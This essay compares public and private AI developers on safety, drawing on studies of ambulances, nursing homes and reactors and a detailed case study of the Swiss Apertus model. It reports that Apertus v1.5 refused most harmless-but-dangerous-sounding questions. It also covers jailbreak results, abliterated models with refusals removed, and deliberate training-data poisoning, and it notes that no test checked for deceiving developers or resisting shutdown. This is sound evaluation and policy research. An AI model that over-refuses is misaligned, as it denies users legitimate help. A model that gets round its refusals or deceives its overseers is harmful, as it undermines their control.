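They give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence that it builds. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. Building then carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and holding back a 20% risk, so a government that cares only about survival would build, and would still do so if the risk of building were 19%. Revenue plays no part in this calculation. The government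 accepts a risk that most shareholders would find unacceptable, because it fears the alternative more.

Katzke and Futerman add that a race gives states a reason to move staff and computing power from controlling AI to making it more capable, and that they would have to do this quickly and in secret, so voters would have little say. This argument depends on states believing that AI would give them a decisive military advantage, so an arms race over a small national model for schools is unlikely. The third premise is therefore most believable for laboratories whose work doesn't interest the military.

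Katzke and Futerman don't think a race is inevitable, because both countries would be better off if neither built it. In their simplified game, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would contradict their argument.) If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, the average payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine. The payoffs are invented, but they show why Katzke and Futerman care so much about inspections. Each government needs some evidence that the other is holding back, though perhaps not much.

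Brundage hopes that a merged Western project would use its lead to slow down. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a tentative note from the research organisation Forethought, casts doubt on this. Pooling computing power could lengthen the American lead, but China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find a pause harder to defend politically, even with a longer lead.

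Forethought adds that companies have some reason to examine one another's models and publish safety research, if only to look more responsible than their rivals. A merged project would lose that incentive. Its designers could build in checks and balances, but these would be "easier to go back on" than real competition because a government can drop its own rules. Forethought's best guess, which it describes as very uncertain, is that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

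### Would outside regulators and open publication solve the problem?

Supporters of public developers can accept this history and blame the way the agencies were set up, since NASA and the weapons plants judged their own safety. A public AI laboratory could answer to an outside regulator that can stop a release, and it could publish its data, methods and test results.

NASA's experience suggests that the regulator needs the power to stop things. After Challenger, the agency created a new safety office but didn't give it the direct authority over safety across the agency that the Rogers Commission had recommended. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation 17 years later, but didn't. Outside reviewers of NASA's return to flight after Columbia, whose observations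 SpaceRef published, thought that many fundamental concerns persisted. *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* describes how, three years after Columbia, the agency sent a redesigned fuel tank to the launch site before it had finished testing the tank, because it wanted to complete the space station by 2010.

In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an outside watchdog for the weapons plants. The board can investigate and publish recommendations, and the Energy Secretary must respond to them, but it can't order a plant to shut down.

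Neither safeguard requires public ownership. A regulator could also stop a company's release, and a law could make companies publish their test results. The state may even be harder to regulate than a company. In the 1980s the US Justice Department held that one federal agency couldn't sue another, and until Congress changed the law in 1992, states couldn't fine federal plants for breaking hazardous-waste rules. After the raid on Rocky Flats, prosecutors charged the contractor and not the Energy Department. Officials who punish a public laboratory embarrass their own government and penalize colleagues, and any fine comes out of public money.

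Public ownership does make openness easier. A company that published its training data and methods would be giving them to competitors, so it will fight any law that requires this. A laboratory with nothing to sell loses no income by publishing, and it could let outside scientists check nearly everything it does. It would still have to hold back whatever might help an attacker, and it could be this open only if its government wasn't trying to keep its methods from a rival state. A group of universities could probably meet that last condition, but a national project to beat China could not, even though it would benefit most from outside scrutiny.

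## What other industries show about ownership and safety

NASA and Rocky Flats show that public bodies can cut corners, but neither had a private counterpart doing the same work, so we can't tell from them whether a company would have been more careful. Some other industries have many operators with different kinds of owners, and researchers have compared their safety records. None of these industries is much like frontier AI, but the comparisons help explain when the profit motive makes an operator careless and when it makes one more careful.

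### What a contract can't cover

Much of this research starts from a theory that Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) worked out for prisons in *The Proper Scope of Government*. A government can employ a warden or pay a contractor to run a prison. Either way, a contract can settle the basics, but nobody can foresee everything. The manager can therefore put effort into cutting costs and improving the prison in ways the contract doesn't mention. Cutting costs, for example by hiring cheaper guards, usually makes the prison worse.

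The important difference is who decides the questions that the contract leaves open. A contractor who finds a way to save money can go ahead and keep the savings, while the public bears the harm. A government employee needs permission, and the government will weigh the harm before agreeing. The employee also gets only part of any benefit, because they must bargain with the government, which may be able to use the idea without them.

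Suppose effort costing *x* thousand dollars saves 20√*x* thousand dollars. An effort of $1,000 then saves $20,000, and an effort of $100,000 saves $200,000. Beyond $100,000, another dollar of effort saves less than a dollar. Suppose also that every dollar saved causes 80 cents of harm that the contract doesn't cover.

The contractor ignores the harm and puts in $100,000 of effort. That saves $200,000 and does $160,000 of harm, so after subtracting the effort, society is $60,000 worse off. An employee has to share the net gain, 20 cents on each dollar saved, with the government. If the government couldn't use the idea without the employee, they split the gain equally and the employee gets 10 cents. At that rate the employee puts in only $1,000 of effort, which saves $20,000, does $16,000 of harm and leaves society $3,000 better off. The ideal is $4,000 of effort, which would leave society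 $4,000 better off, so the employee does slightly too little and the contractor does far too much.

The result changes when cost-cutting does less harm:

| Harm per dollar saved | Society's gain with a contractor | Society's gain with an employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $80,000 | $61,000 |
| 33 cents | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| 80 cents | –$60,000 | $3,000 |

Improvements work differently from savings, because a contractor gets nothing for a better prison unless the government agrees to pay for it. Suppose effort on improvements has the same returns as effort on savings. The contractor, who gets half the value, puts in $25,000 of effort and produces an improvement worth $100,000, as would an irreplaceable employee. But if the government could get half the value of any idea without the employee, the employee would receive only a quarter and produce an improvement worth $50,000. Allowing for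 these weaker incentives, the employee does better than the contractor only when each dollar saved does more than about 63 cents of harm, up from 33 cents.

The theory therefore favours public provision when cost cuts do a lot of harm that no contract covers, as long as improvements don't matter much or public employees have good reasons to make them. It favours private provision when cost cuts do little harm, or when there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives. It also favours private provision when customers can judge quality and choose between many suppliers, because a supplier then has to charge less if quality slips.

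Hart and colleagues first assume that the government wants what is best for the public, then consider what happens if it doesn't. A corrupt politician will privatise too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a long contract than a warden will pay for a job. A politician who rewards supporters with public jobs will privatise too little.

The theory also applies to AI companies that work for themselves, since Hart and colleagues point out that a regulation is a kind of incomplete contract. A regulation can require a developer to run a list of tests, but it is much harder to require the testers to look hard for problems nobody has thought of, or to specify how worried the director should be by an ambiguous result. A company in a hurry can save time on both.

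For simplicity, the model excludes cuts that do more harm than they save, but skipping a test could easily be such a cut if it led to the release of a dangerous AI system. If each dollar saved in the example did $2 of harm, the contractor would leave society $300,000 worse off, and the employee would make no cuts. But better methods of making AI safe count as improvements, and a public laboratory with weak incentives might invent fewer of them, even if it was good at avoiding shortcuts.

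### Ambulances in Stockholm

Stockholm County pays for all its ambulances. A public company runs some of them, and private firms run the rest under five-year contracts won at auction. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, used this arrangement to test the theory. Patients can't choose between them, and dispatchers have instructions to send the nearest suitable ambulance, whoever owns it.

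Private ambulances worked more in the suburbs, where the population is different, so simply comparing them with public ambulances would have been misleading. Knutsson and Tyrefors took about 1.08 million call-outs from 2009 to 2016 and divided the county into rectangles of roughly 190 by 140 metres. They compared patients who had called from the same rectangle, some of whom got a private ambulance only because it happened to be closer or free. They checked 36 characteristics, such as age and earlier illnesses, and only two differed significantly between the groups. That is about as many as chance would produce, and both differences were tiny.

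The county could fine firms for setting off too slowly, and it monitored how long ambulances took to reach patients. Private crews set off 8 seconds sooner and arrived 61 seconds sooner, about 8% faster on both measures. They also cost about a fifth less per hour, €94 compared with €117.

Fines did not depend on whether patients survived. About 31% of patients died within three years, and the share was 0.42 percentage points higher for those who got a private ambulance. Private firms answered about 100,000 calls a year, so the difference amounts to roughly 420 extra deaths for each year of service.

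Public crews left about 10% of patients at home instead of taking them to hospital, and the rate for private crews was 3.2 percentage points higher. Private crews also diagnosed fewer heart and circulation problems, though they were just as likely to recognise a cardiac arrest, which is hard to miss. The extra deaths were mainly among patients left at home. The county paid the firms a fixed amount, so they had no financial reason to leave patients there.

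Knutsson and Tyrefors blame how the firms cut staff costs. Private crews worked longer hours, relied more on overtime and temporary workers, and got less training. One firm employed people through a subsidiary to get around the legal limit on overtime. The contract required a specialist nurse in every emergency ambulance, but that requirement can't ensure the nurse is rested or good at diagnosis.

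Using private firms saved the county up to €6.2 million a year. Even on Knutsson and Tyrefors's most cautious assumptions, the lost years of life were worth €10 million, or at least €1.60 for every euro saved. Hart and colleagues excluded this case, in which the harm exceeds the savings.

This is the best-designed comparison of public and private operators here, but it covers one public company and at most three private firms, only two of which remained after 2011. The difference could come from how those particular firms were managed. Some of the evidence about staffing comes from newspapers and unions, and the data on employees are too limited to confirm all of it. The county may also have written poor contracts. IFN's *Procure Better* describes a follow-up project, led by Tyrefors, on whether stricter requirements and buyers with more expertise could solve the problem.

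Swedish elderly care seems to show the opposite. A study by Bergman and others, described on the blog Healthcare Economist, used data from 1990 to 2009 and found that deaths fell when private providers were allowed in. Competition increased at the same time, so the benefit may not have come from private ownership itself. Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that the results differ because people can choose a care provider but not an ambulance. People can also choose a chatbot, but a dangerous model may harm people who don't use it.

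### Nursing homes and impatient owners

Nursing homes are useful for studying charities, one of the five kinds of public-interest developer. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies and concluded that not-for-profit homes gave better care on average. For example, their residents had 9% lower odds of pressure sores (margin of error 2% to 17%). The not-for-profit homes also used 7% fewer physical restraints and had 10% fewer faults in government inspections, but these two differences could be due to chance.

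Residents weren't assigned to homes at random, so some of the gap may come from differences in who lives in each kind. Families with the means to choose may prefer charities. Homes of each kind also vary a lot, and plenty of for-profit homes are better than nearby charity homes.

Private equity funds buy companies and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years, so they allow a sharper test of the effect of pressure on an owner. They owned less than 1% of American skilled nursing homes in 2005 and 9% in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). Most of the other homes were also run for profit. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains that this allowed researchers to separate the effect of private equity from the effects of an ordinary profit motive and of joining a chain.

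In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to study nursing homes bought by private equity firms. They found that going to one of these homes raised short-term mortality by 11%, after correcting for the fact that the homes took in patients who were less likely to die. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards fell after the purchases. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the increase at 10% and estimated 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

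The 11% applies only to patients who might have gone to either kind of home, and Gupta and colleagues say the harm fell on a subset of patients. Still, this is about the best evidence outside AI for the first premise, that competition for revenue makes developers less careful. The private equity homes did the same work under the same regulators as their for-profit neighbours, but their owners wanted higher returns. Owners who want quick returns might also push an AI company harder than owners willing to wait, even if both want a profit.

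### Nuclear reactors under market pressure

The study of nuclear reactors points in the opposite direction. Before the late 1990s, most American reactors belonged to utilities whose prices regulators set based on the utilities' costs. Most of these utilities were owned by private shareholders, not the government. When states opened their electricity markets, about half of the country's reactors passed to independent producers, which sold power at market prices.

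Safety at the sold reactors at least did not get worse, although critics had expected the new owners to skimp on it. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in the safety records of sold and unsold reactors over the same period, which removes any trend that affected the whole industry. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because these problems are rare. The sold plants were also producing much more electricity.

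Hausman (2014), writing for a London School of Economics blog, suggests that reactor owners in competitive markets had more to lose from safety problems than utilities that could pass their costs on to customers. A finished reactor is cheap to run, so in a competitive market its owner makes a lot of money every day it operates, and loses that income if a safety problem closes the plant for weeks.

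Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalyzed unplanned emergency shutdowns, correcting what they regarded as mistakes in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms in the same journal. If Lei and Tsai are right, selling the reactors may not have made them safer, but that wouldn't show that it made them more dangerous.

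Results from other countries' reactors are less encouraging about markets. Benson (2019) studied reactor reliability around the world in *Unbundling the Atom* and found that the effects of opening electricity markets varied widely by country, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. American reactors also outperformed those in other rich countries that had liberalised earlier and more thoroughly. Reliability isn't the same as safety, but this suggests that something besides market pressure was helping the American plants.

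The regulator is a good candidate. Hausman's explanation works only if somebody can shut down an unsafe plant, and Hausman warns that the results might not hold under weaker rules. Other research also suggests that regulation matters. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) reports that reactors with longer licensing reviews later reported fewer safety events. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that plants far from the regulator's regional offices tended to get less experienced inspectors. It estimates that doubling an inspector's experience raises staff scores in emergency training by only 0.3 percentage points, but that this would avoid about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue across the industry.

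No meltdown happened at either group of plants, so Hausman couldn't measure the risk of one directly. Hausman assumes instead that plants with fewer small accidents are also less likely to have a huge one. Hausman also points out that companies' liability for a disaster is limited, so without regulation they have too little incentive of their own to be careful.

### Public polluters and their regulators

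If an outside regulator matters that much, it also matters whether it can control a public operator. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) argue in *When Governments Regulate Governments* that it often can't. A company can usually cover the cost of a new filter by raising its prices, whereas a public manager may have to ask politicians for the money. A regulator can threaten to put a company out of business, but it can hardly do that to a city's only water supplier. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal battles over the Tellico Dam, and then Congress passed an exemption.

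They tested the argument on two American laws, one on air pollution and one on drinking water. The air pollution records covered 3,102 power plants (about 11% public) and 1,009 hospitals (about 18% public) from 2000 to 2011. The drinking water records covered 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, most of them public and each serving at least 10,000 people. They adjusted for factors such as a facility's size, local poverty and the state it was in.

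Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to be violating air pollution rules and about 20% more likely to be on the list of serious violators. Public water utilities broke health limits about 14% more often than private ones, and testing and reporting rules about 29% more often. The last figure may be the most relevant to AI, because those violations mostly mean that staff didn't take samples or report results when they should have, which is a management failure rather than the bad luck of having a polluted river.

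Regulators were about 20% less likely to fine a public plant or hospital that broke the air pollution law. Public facilities also received slightly fewer sanctions of other kinds, though these differences weren't statistically significant.

The comparison has two main weaknesses. Public facilities may have harder jobs, because cities often have to serve places that no company wants to serve, and adjusting for the local population may not capture this. The gap between public and private facilities was also no longer significant when Konisky and Teodoro included all large air polluters rather than just power plants and hospitals. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

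Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson found a different pattern under the Clean Water Act, according to the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*. They studied 728 private facilities and 1,787 public ones in six states between 1997 and 2016. City sewage plants exceeded pollution limits more often than private facilities, but they were much better at reporting their pollution, and regulators punished them more often. Other public facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, broke the limits less often than private ones and received less attention from regulators. After a punishment, public facilities committed fewer violations, while private ones showed no clear change.

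So public managers don't simply ignore regulators, and Earnhart and Jacobson's results suggest that a reprimand may work even when a fine wouldn't hurt much. But a sewage plant has little choice about what flows into it. A better comparison for an AI laboratory would be a public body that chose its own projects and had powerful politicians who wanted them finished, and neither study isolates such bodies.

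### How far the lessons carry over to AI

In these industries, profit-seeking operators did well when somebody could measure and punish their failures, such as late ambulance departures or reactor shutdowns. They did worse when the danger was hard to see until much later, or when their owners could gain by cutting staff. So for AI, it matters how much of the danger anyone can measure.

Some parts of AI safety can be measured. Testers can count how often a model gives dangerous instructions or leaks private data, and a law could set a limit. Companies would probably meet it, perhaps faster than a public laboratory would. But they would also have a reason to prepare for the test and neglect whatever it left out. Private ambulances similarly arrived sooner than public ones but missed more heart problems.

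Catastrophic risks are much harder to measure. Reactor engineers understand fairly well how a small fault can turn into a large accident, so counting small faults helps them judge the risk. Nobody knows whether an AI model that behaves well in ordinary use would still behave well if it had the chance to do something disastrous. For the harms that worry safety researchers most, AI is therefore more like ambulances than reactors in how hard safety is to measure.

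An outside regulator could help, but American AI laboratories have nothing like the nuclear regulator, which conducts long licensing reviews, sends inspectors and can shut a plant. The most dangerous AI experiments may also take place long before a company asks to release anything. A strong regulator would weaken the case for a public developer, because it could make companies more careful and might have less power over a government laboratory. Without one, it matters more that the operator has less to gain from cutting corners.

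The reactor owners also had a lot to lose from a fairly small accident, because a closed plant earns nothing. An AI company whose new model goes wrong may lose customers, but it can often go back to the previous model while it fixes the problem. Caution also costs the AI company more, because a model released late may already be out of date. A reactor that starts up a month late loses only a month of sales, since its electricity is still as good as anyone else's.

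An AI company's owners have some reason to avoid a disaster that could ruin them, but less if they expect to be ruined anyway. Hausman warns that the reactor results might not apply to a plant about to close, because an owner with no future profits to protect could skip repairs. A developer that is running out of money and needs one more successful release to survive would be in much the same position.

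## What Apertus and other developers without revenue targets have done about safety

Prisons, ambulances and reactors provide only indirect evidence of how an AI developer without profit-seeking owners would behave. A few such developers already exist. None works at the frontier, but they allow a direct test of the fourth premise, that a developer freed from revenue pressure will spend the time and money on safety. The best-documented case is Apertus.

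### The Swiss project

ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained the larger one on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The training used up to 4,096 chips of the centre's Alps machine, one of the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world.

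Training Apertus took about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fifteenth of 10^26, a level most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not exceed. That is also nearly seven times the limit that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose for everyone outside a laboratory set up by treaty, so their plan would make Apertus illegal.

The group published the weights, the code, copies of the model saved during training, and instructions for rebuilding the training data. Anyone may use and alter them, including for profit. Version 1.5, released in July 2026 after 2 to 4 trillion more tokens of training, can also take in images and sound and has an optional mode for working through a problem before answering.

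Imanol Schlag, one of the project's three leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The group therefore had no shareholders to satisfy and no close rival to beat. If freedom from these pressures is enough to make a developer put safety first, the Apertus group should have done so.

### Taking material out of the training data

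Much of the group's extra care went into deciding what the model shouldn't read. The first step concerned consent. Websites can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone, and many now use it to turn away AI companies. But models learn largely from old archives of the web, and a site that objects today may have had no reason to object when somebody copied it in 2015. The Apertus group applied today's wishes to yesterday's copies:

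1. They ranked web domains by how much text each contributed, and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages.
2. They fetched each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. Where the file turned away AI crawlers, they deleted the blocked pages from the whole archive, which ran from 2013 to 2024.

Sites without such a file stayed in the data. The deletions removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. A company racing to release a better model would be reluctant to give up that much data voluntarily.

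Next, a program searched for email addresses, bank account numbers and IP addresses, and replaced each with a marker to remove personal data. Such details are easy to find because they follow fixed patterns, but the same method can't find somebody's medical history.

The group then trained a classifier to spot toxic text in each of nine languages and dropped the 5% of documents with the highest scores. The classifiers looked for violence, abuse, and prejudice about race, gender, religion or disability, so a calmly written chapter on how nerve agents work would pass. For version 1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026), the programme that runs the project, lists much the same filters (licences, opt-outs, personal data and toxic content), none of which targets knowledge that could help someone kill many people.

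### Stopping the model from reciting its sources

Models can memorise passages they meet often in training and repeat them word for word, which may expose private details or break copyright. Ordinary training adjusts a model to better predict each token of a text. The Apertus group used a variant called the Goldfish method, which skips this adjustment for about 2% of tokens. The model still receives those tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them, so it is likely to get them wrong when reproducing the passage.

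A formula uses the 50 tokens before each position to determine where the gaps go, so a passage has the same gaps every time it appears. If the gaps moved, the model would eventually be trained on every word.

To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some of them 128 times. They gave the finished model the start of each passage and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. The overlap was about 18% even for the most repeated passages, no higher than for passages the model had never seen.

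Of 10,672 passages planted in the training data, the model reproduced 22 almost word for word, all from famous texts such as Shakespeare and the Bible. The web holds many copies of these texts with slightly different line breaks. Changing one of the 50 tokens before a given token can change whether that token is excluded from the training loss, so the model could learn from one copy the tokens excluded in another.

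They also added poisoned text to the training data. An attacker might post material online in the hope that future models will learn from it to misbehave, and the group wanted to study how this works during a real training run. They published the poisoned examples too. A company would probably hesitate to sell a model it had poisoned on purpose, so a developer without customers can do this kind of safety research more easily.

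### A charter for the model

The group also wrote a charter of 11 articles on how the model should behave, based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus. Article 4 requires the model to refuse harmful requests, even if they sound legitimate. Article 10 requires it to leave final decisions to people and to have no interests of its own, including "any form of self-preservation or power-seeking".

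Apertus's developers used the charter to train the model's answers to questions on controversial subjects. Several models first wrote answers to each question. Alibaba's Qwen3 model then received the full text of the charter and rated every answer from 1 to 9, and training pushed Apertus towards the kinds of answers that had scored well. The method follows an approach that Anthropic developed, so the public project relied on companies for both its alignment technique and the model that rated the answers.

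The group also asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. On average, 97% of those with an opinion agreed. This isn't very strong evidence that the charter captures Swiss values, because few people oppose accuracy or courtesy, and people mostly disagree when two good principles conflict. Respondents ranked verified facts and sound reasoning first, with preventing harm and human control also near the top.

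Publishing the charter lets outsiders compare the model's behaviour with what its makers wanted. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger version 1.5 model's score on a test of how well its answers follow the charter rose from 42 to 72 out of 100 during the later stages of training. But a language model scores the answers in such tests, and following a charter in conversation is much easier than following it when someone is trying hard to misuse the model.

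### How Apertus scored on standard tests

The most relevant standard test is HarmBench, which measures the percentage of harmful requests a model complies with, so a lower score is better. The requests cover topics such as chemical weapons, cybercrime, harassment and reproducing copyrighted text. Testers make some requests plainly and wrap others in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick models into complying. A second test, BBQ, measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people, and a higher score is better.

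Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran both tests on the first version of Apertus and on many other models whose weights are public. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | HarmBench, overall | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 | 67.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Ai2, an American charity | 22.5 | 9.7 | 25.1 | 76.6 |
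| EuroLLM 22B | Consortium with EU funding | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 66.3 |
| Salamandra 7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | 14.5 | 10.3 | 15.4 | 63.9 |
| Teuken 7B | Consortium with German state funding | 45.3 | 53.3 | 43.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba | 10.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 49.4 | 29.1 | 53.5 | 74.5 |

Apertus did better than the models from Meta and Google on plain requests, and about as well as Ai2's. But the table doesn't show that public money makes a model safer. Publicly funded projects got both the best overall score and one of the worst, and Alibaba did clearly better than Apertus. Weak models can also score well by accident, because a model that writes useless instructions for a bomb may not count as having helped.

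Jailbreaks more than tripled the rate at which Apertus complied with harmful requests. Its developers hadn't tried to prevent this. They reasoned that anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, so whoever offers the model to the public should add a filter around it. Although they had no sales target, they also wanted Apertus to be widely used, and worried that too much emphasis on safety would make it less helpful.

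Apertus's developers did try to close the safety gap between languages. Most safety tests are in English, and translating a harmful request can be enough to get past a model's training. On a test in 12 languages, the larger Apertus model scored similarly in all of them, including Serbian, Bengali and Thai, although the scores weren't especially good.

Version 1.5 appears considerably safer on benchmarks. The larger model's BBQ score rose to 80.5, and it became better at recognising implied prejudice. But it also began refusing many more questions that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless. When Xu and colleagues tested it on such questions, it refused 3% after the first stage of post-training and 68% by the end. The smaller model refused 82% by the end. Some of these questions do deserve a refusal, so Xu and colleagues regard only the change between stages as meaningful.

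When an open model refuses harmless questions, it annoys honest users, who are the most likely to keep the refusals switched on. Someone with bad intentions can remove the refusals in an afternoon, so what the model can do without them matters much more.

### Looking for dangerous abilities

The Apertus group removed the refusals from the first version of its model and asked for instructions for making weapons at home. The model named some worrying ingredients, but the group judged that nothing it produced was more useful than what people can quickly find elsewhere. The group also described recipes that experts know to be dangerous and asked what would happen. Apertus gave generic warnings and didn't identify any of the recipes as a route to a weapon.

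For version 1.5 the testing became more formal. Before release, the team tested every candidate model by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They used both the ordinary version and an "abliterated" one, in which they had disabled the part of the model's internal workings that produces refusals. The safety lead then made a recommendation, which informed the decision on whether to release. Three outside organisations got early access:

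- Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested whether the model could help with hacking.
- The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence ministry, looked at the overall risk.
- Spiez Laboratory, the government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, looked at weapons.

This is a respectable process for a university project, and it shows that at least some public developers do check their models. Xu and colleagues report that the abliterated models, which had been altered to stop refusing requests, produced realistic-looking weapon recipes, but none was complete enough to follow at home and none added to what is already on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found that the model was of limited use to hackers, much less useful to them than other common open models, and that it formatted its output too unreliably to automate an attack.

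The team left biological and nuclear weapons out of their tests because they assumed an attacker of moderate skill working at home, and these weapons need special equipment and hard-to-get materials. They add that such tests matter for frontier models but aren't a main concern for a medium-sized one. That is a sensible way to spend limited effort, but the people who worry most about AI and biology worry about somebody who already has a laboratory and lacks some of the knowledge.

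One standard measure of that knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. The larger Apertus 1.5 model answered 57% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Its score rose by about two percentage points during post-training.

Xu and colleagues list WMDP under safety, but they also publish an average of all 37 of their test scores, which rose from 52.2 to 61.2 for the same model. Those averages can be reproduced only by counting a higher WMDP score as an improvement. This barely changes the average and was very likely an oversight. Still, a team whose main worry was weapons would probably have noticed that its average went up when a model learned more about them.

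Other tests were incomplete. The team meant to check whether people might become unhealthily attached to the model, but didn't finish connecting the test in time, which shows that a release date can prevent a safety check even when no customers are waiting. They covered suicide and self-harm only partly, because they couldn't be sure that their manual tests measured the right thing. They list no test of whether the model would deceive its developers or resist being switched off. A model of this strength might well have done neither, but the fear of losing control of AI is one of the main arguments for public developers.

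The Apertus team decided whether a model was safe enough to release mostly by comparing it with other models. Version 1.5 gave harmful health advice in Serbian without a proper warning, and the team released it anyway, partly because it did better than other common open models. That is defensible when people can download a more dangerous model for free, but if Meta or Alibaba releases a more dangerous model next year, the next Apertus could be more dangerous too and still meet the standard. Companies use the same reasoning when they say they can't pause unless their rivals do.

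### What outsiders found

Because Apertus is open, outsiders have examined it more closely than most models. Some have looked mainly at its documentation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the Swiss developers' summary 54% for transparency (a C) and 61% for usefulness (a C+).

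The summary got full marks for describing public datasets but close to none for crawled data, because the developers reported using crawlers and gave no details. The summary is meant for people who want to know whether a model used their website. Anyone can download the data, but few of these people will search trillions of tokens to find out, so the C is less harsh than it seems. The grade measures how well the developers filled in a form, not how dangerous the model is.

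The United Nations International Computing Centre ran a more practical check on a question-answering system it had built on Apertus to search World Bank documents. In *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026) compared it with an otherwise identical system built on OpenAI's GPT-5. They call the evaluation independent, although Martin Jaggi, a leader of the Apertus project, is a co-author.

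Apertus did worse than the GPT-5 system in almost every comparison. It declined to answer about 50 percentage points less often when the documents didn't contain an answer. Its answers were also 15 to 27 points less accurate, largely because it attached facts to the wrong things. When Dandapani and colleagues put politically loaded falsehoods in their questions, Apertus accepted 93% of them. Even on questions where it had answered a truthful version correctly, it accepted the falsehood 53% of the time. It accepted left-leaning and right-leaning falsehoods about equally often, so it showed no noticeable partisan bias.

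The gap looks smaller on harmful requests, but its size depends on how the answers are judged. The official HarmBench classifier flagged 7 of the Apertus system's 320 answers, or 2.2%, and none of GPT-5's. However, the classifier failed on 47.5% of the Apertus answers because they were too long, and the Apertus rate is about 4% without them. A second judge, which could read all the answers, flagged 12.8% of Apertus's and 0.3% of GPT-5's.

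The Apertus team had published scores for the bare model of 10.3% on plain requests and 31.9% overall, including jailbreaks. Dandapani and colleagues mistake the 31.9% for the plain-request score, and so present the 2.2% as a large drop. The smaller drop from 10.3% gives little sign that the safeguards around the model achieved much.

So the commercial model was safer for public use. GPT-5 is much more capable, and its better accuracy explains part of the gap. It also sometimes returned no answer, which one of the tests counted as a refusal. Even so, OpenAI spends heavily on making its models refuse the right requests, partly because its customers would complain if they didn't. A public developer doesn't have to please customers, but it also lacks their complaints as a reason to do this work.

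In *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*, an October 2026 article for the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo, Ibrahim (2026) asked who benefits most from an open model as cyberattacks become faster and more autonomous. Both defenders and criminals can run such a model on their own machines and adapt it. Orange Cyberdefense's results suggest that for now criminals would choose something other than Apertus 1.5. That is reassuring, but it depends entirely on the model being mediocre at hacking, and the project plans to make each version more capable.

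### Weights that nobody can recall

Developers can't withdraw weights they have published, and this affects how the Apertus project handles even a fairly mild problem, requests to delete personal data. European law lets people make such requests to an organisation. A company that runs its own model can respond by adding a filter the same day. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the download page for the smaller model, offers no such filter. The developers instead promise to improve their data and release new weights at least twice a year, and they ask everybody to download the new ones every six months.

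Users who ignore the request keep the old model. If that model turned out to be unexpectedly good at designing toxins, the developers could only ask again, and users who wanted to misuse it would be the least likely to agree.

The project makes people accept a usage policy and leave an email address before they download the weights. The address helps it warn honest users about a fault. These requirements won't stop anyone who gives a false name or gets a copy from a friend, which the licence allows.

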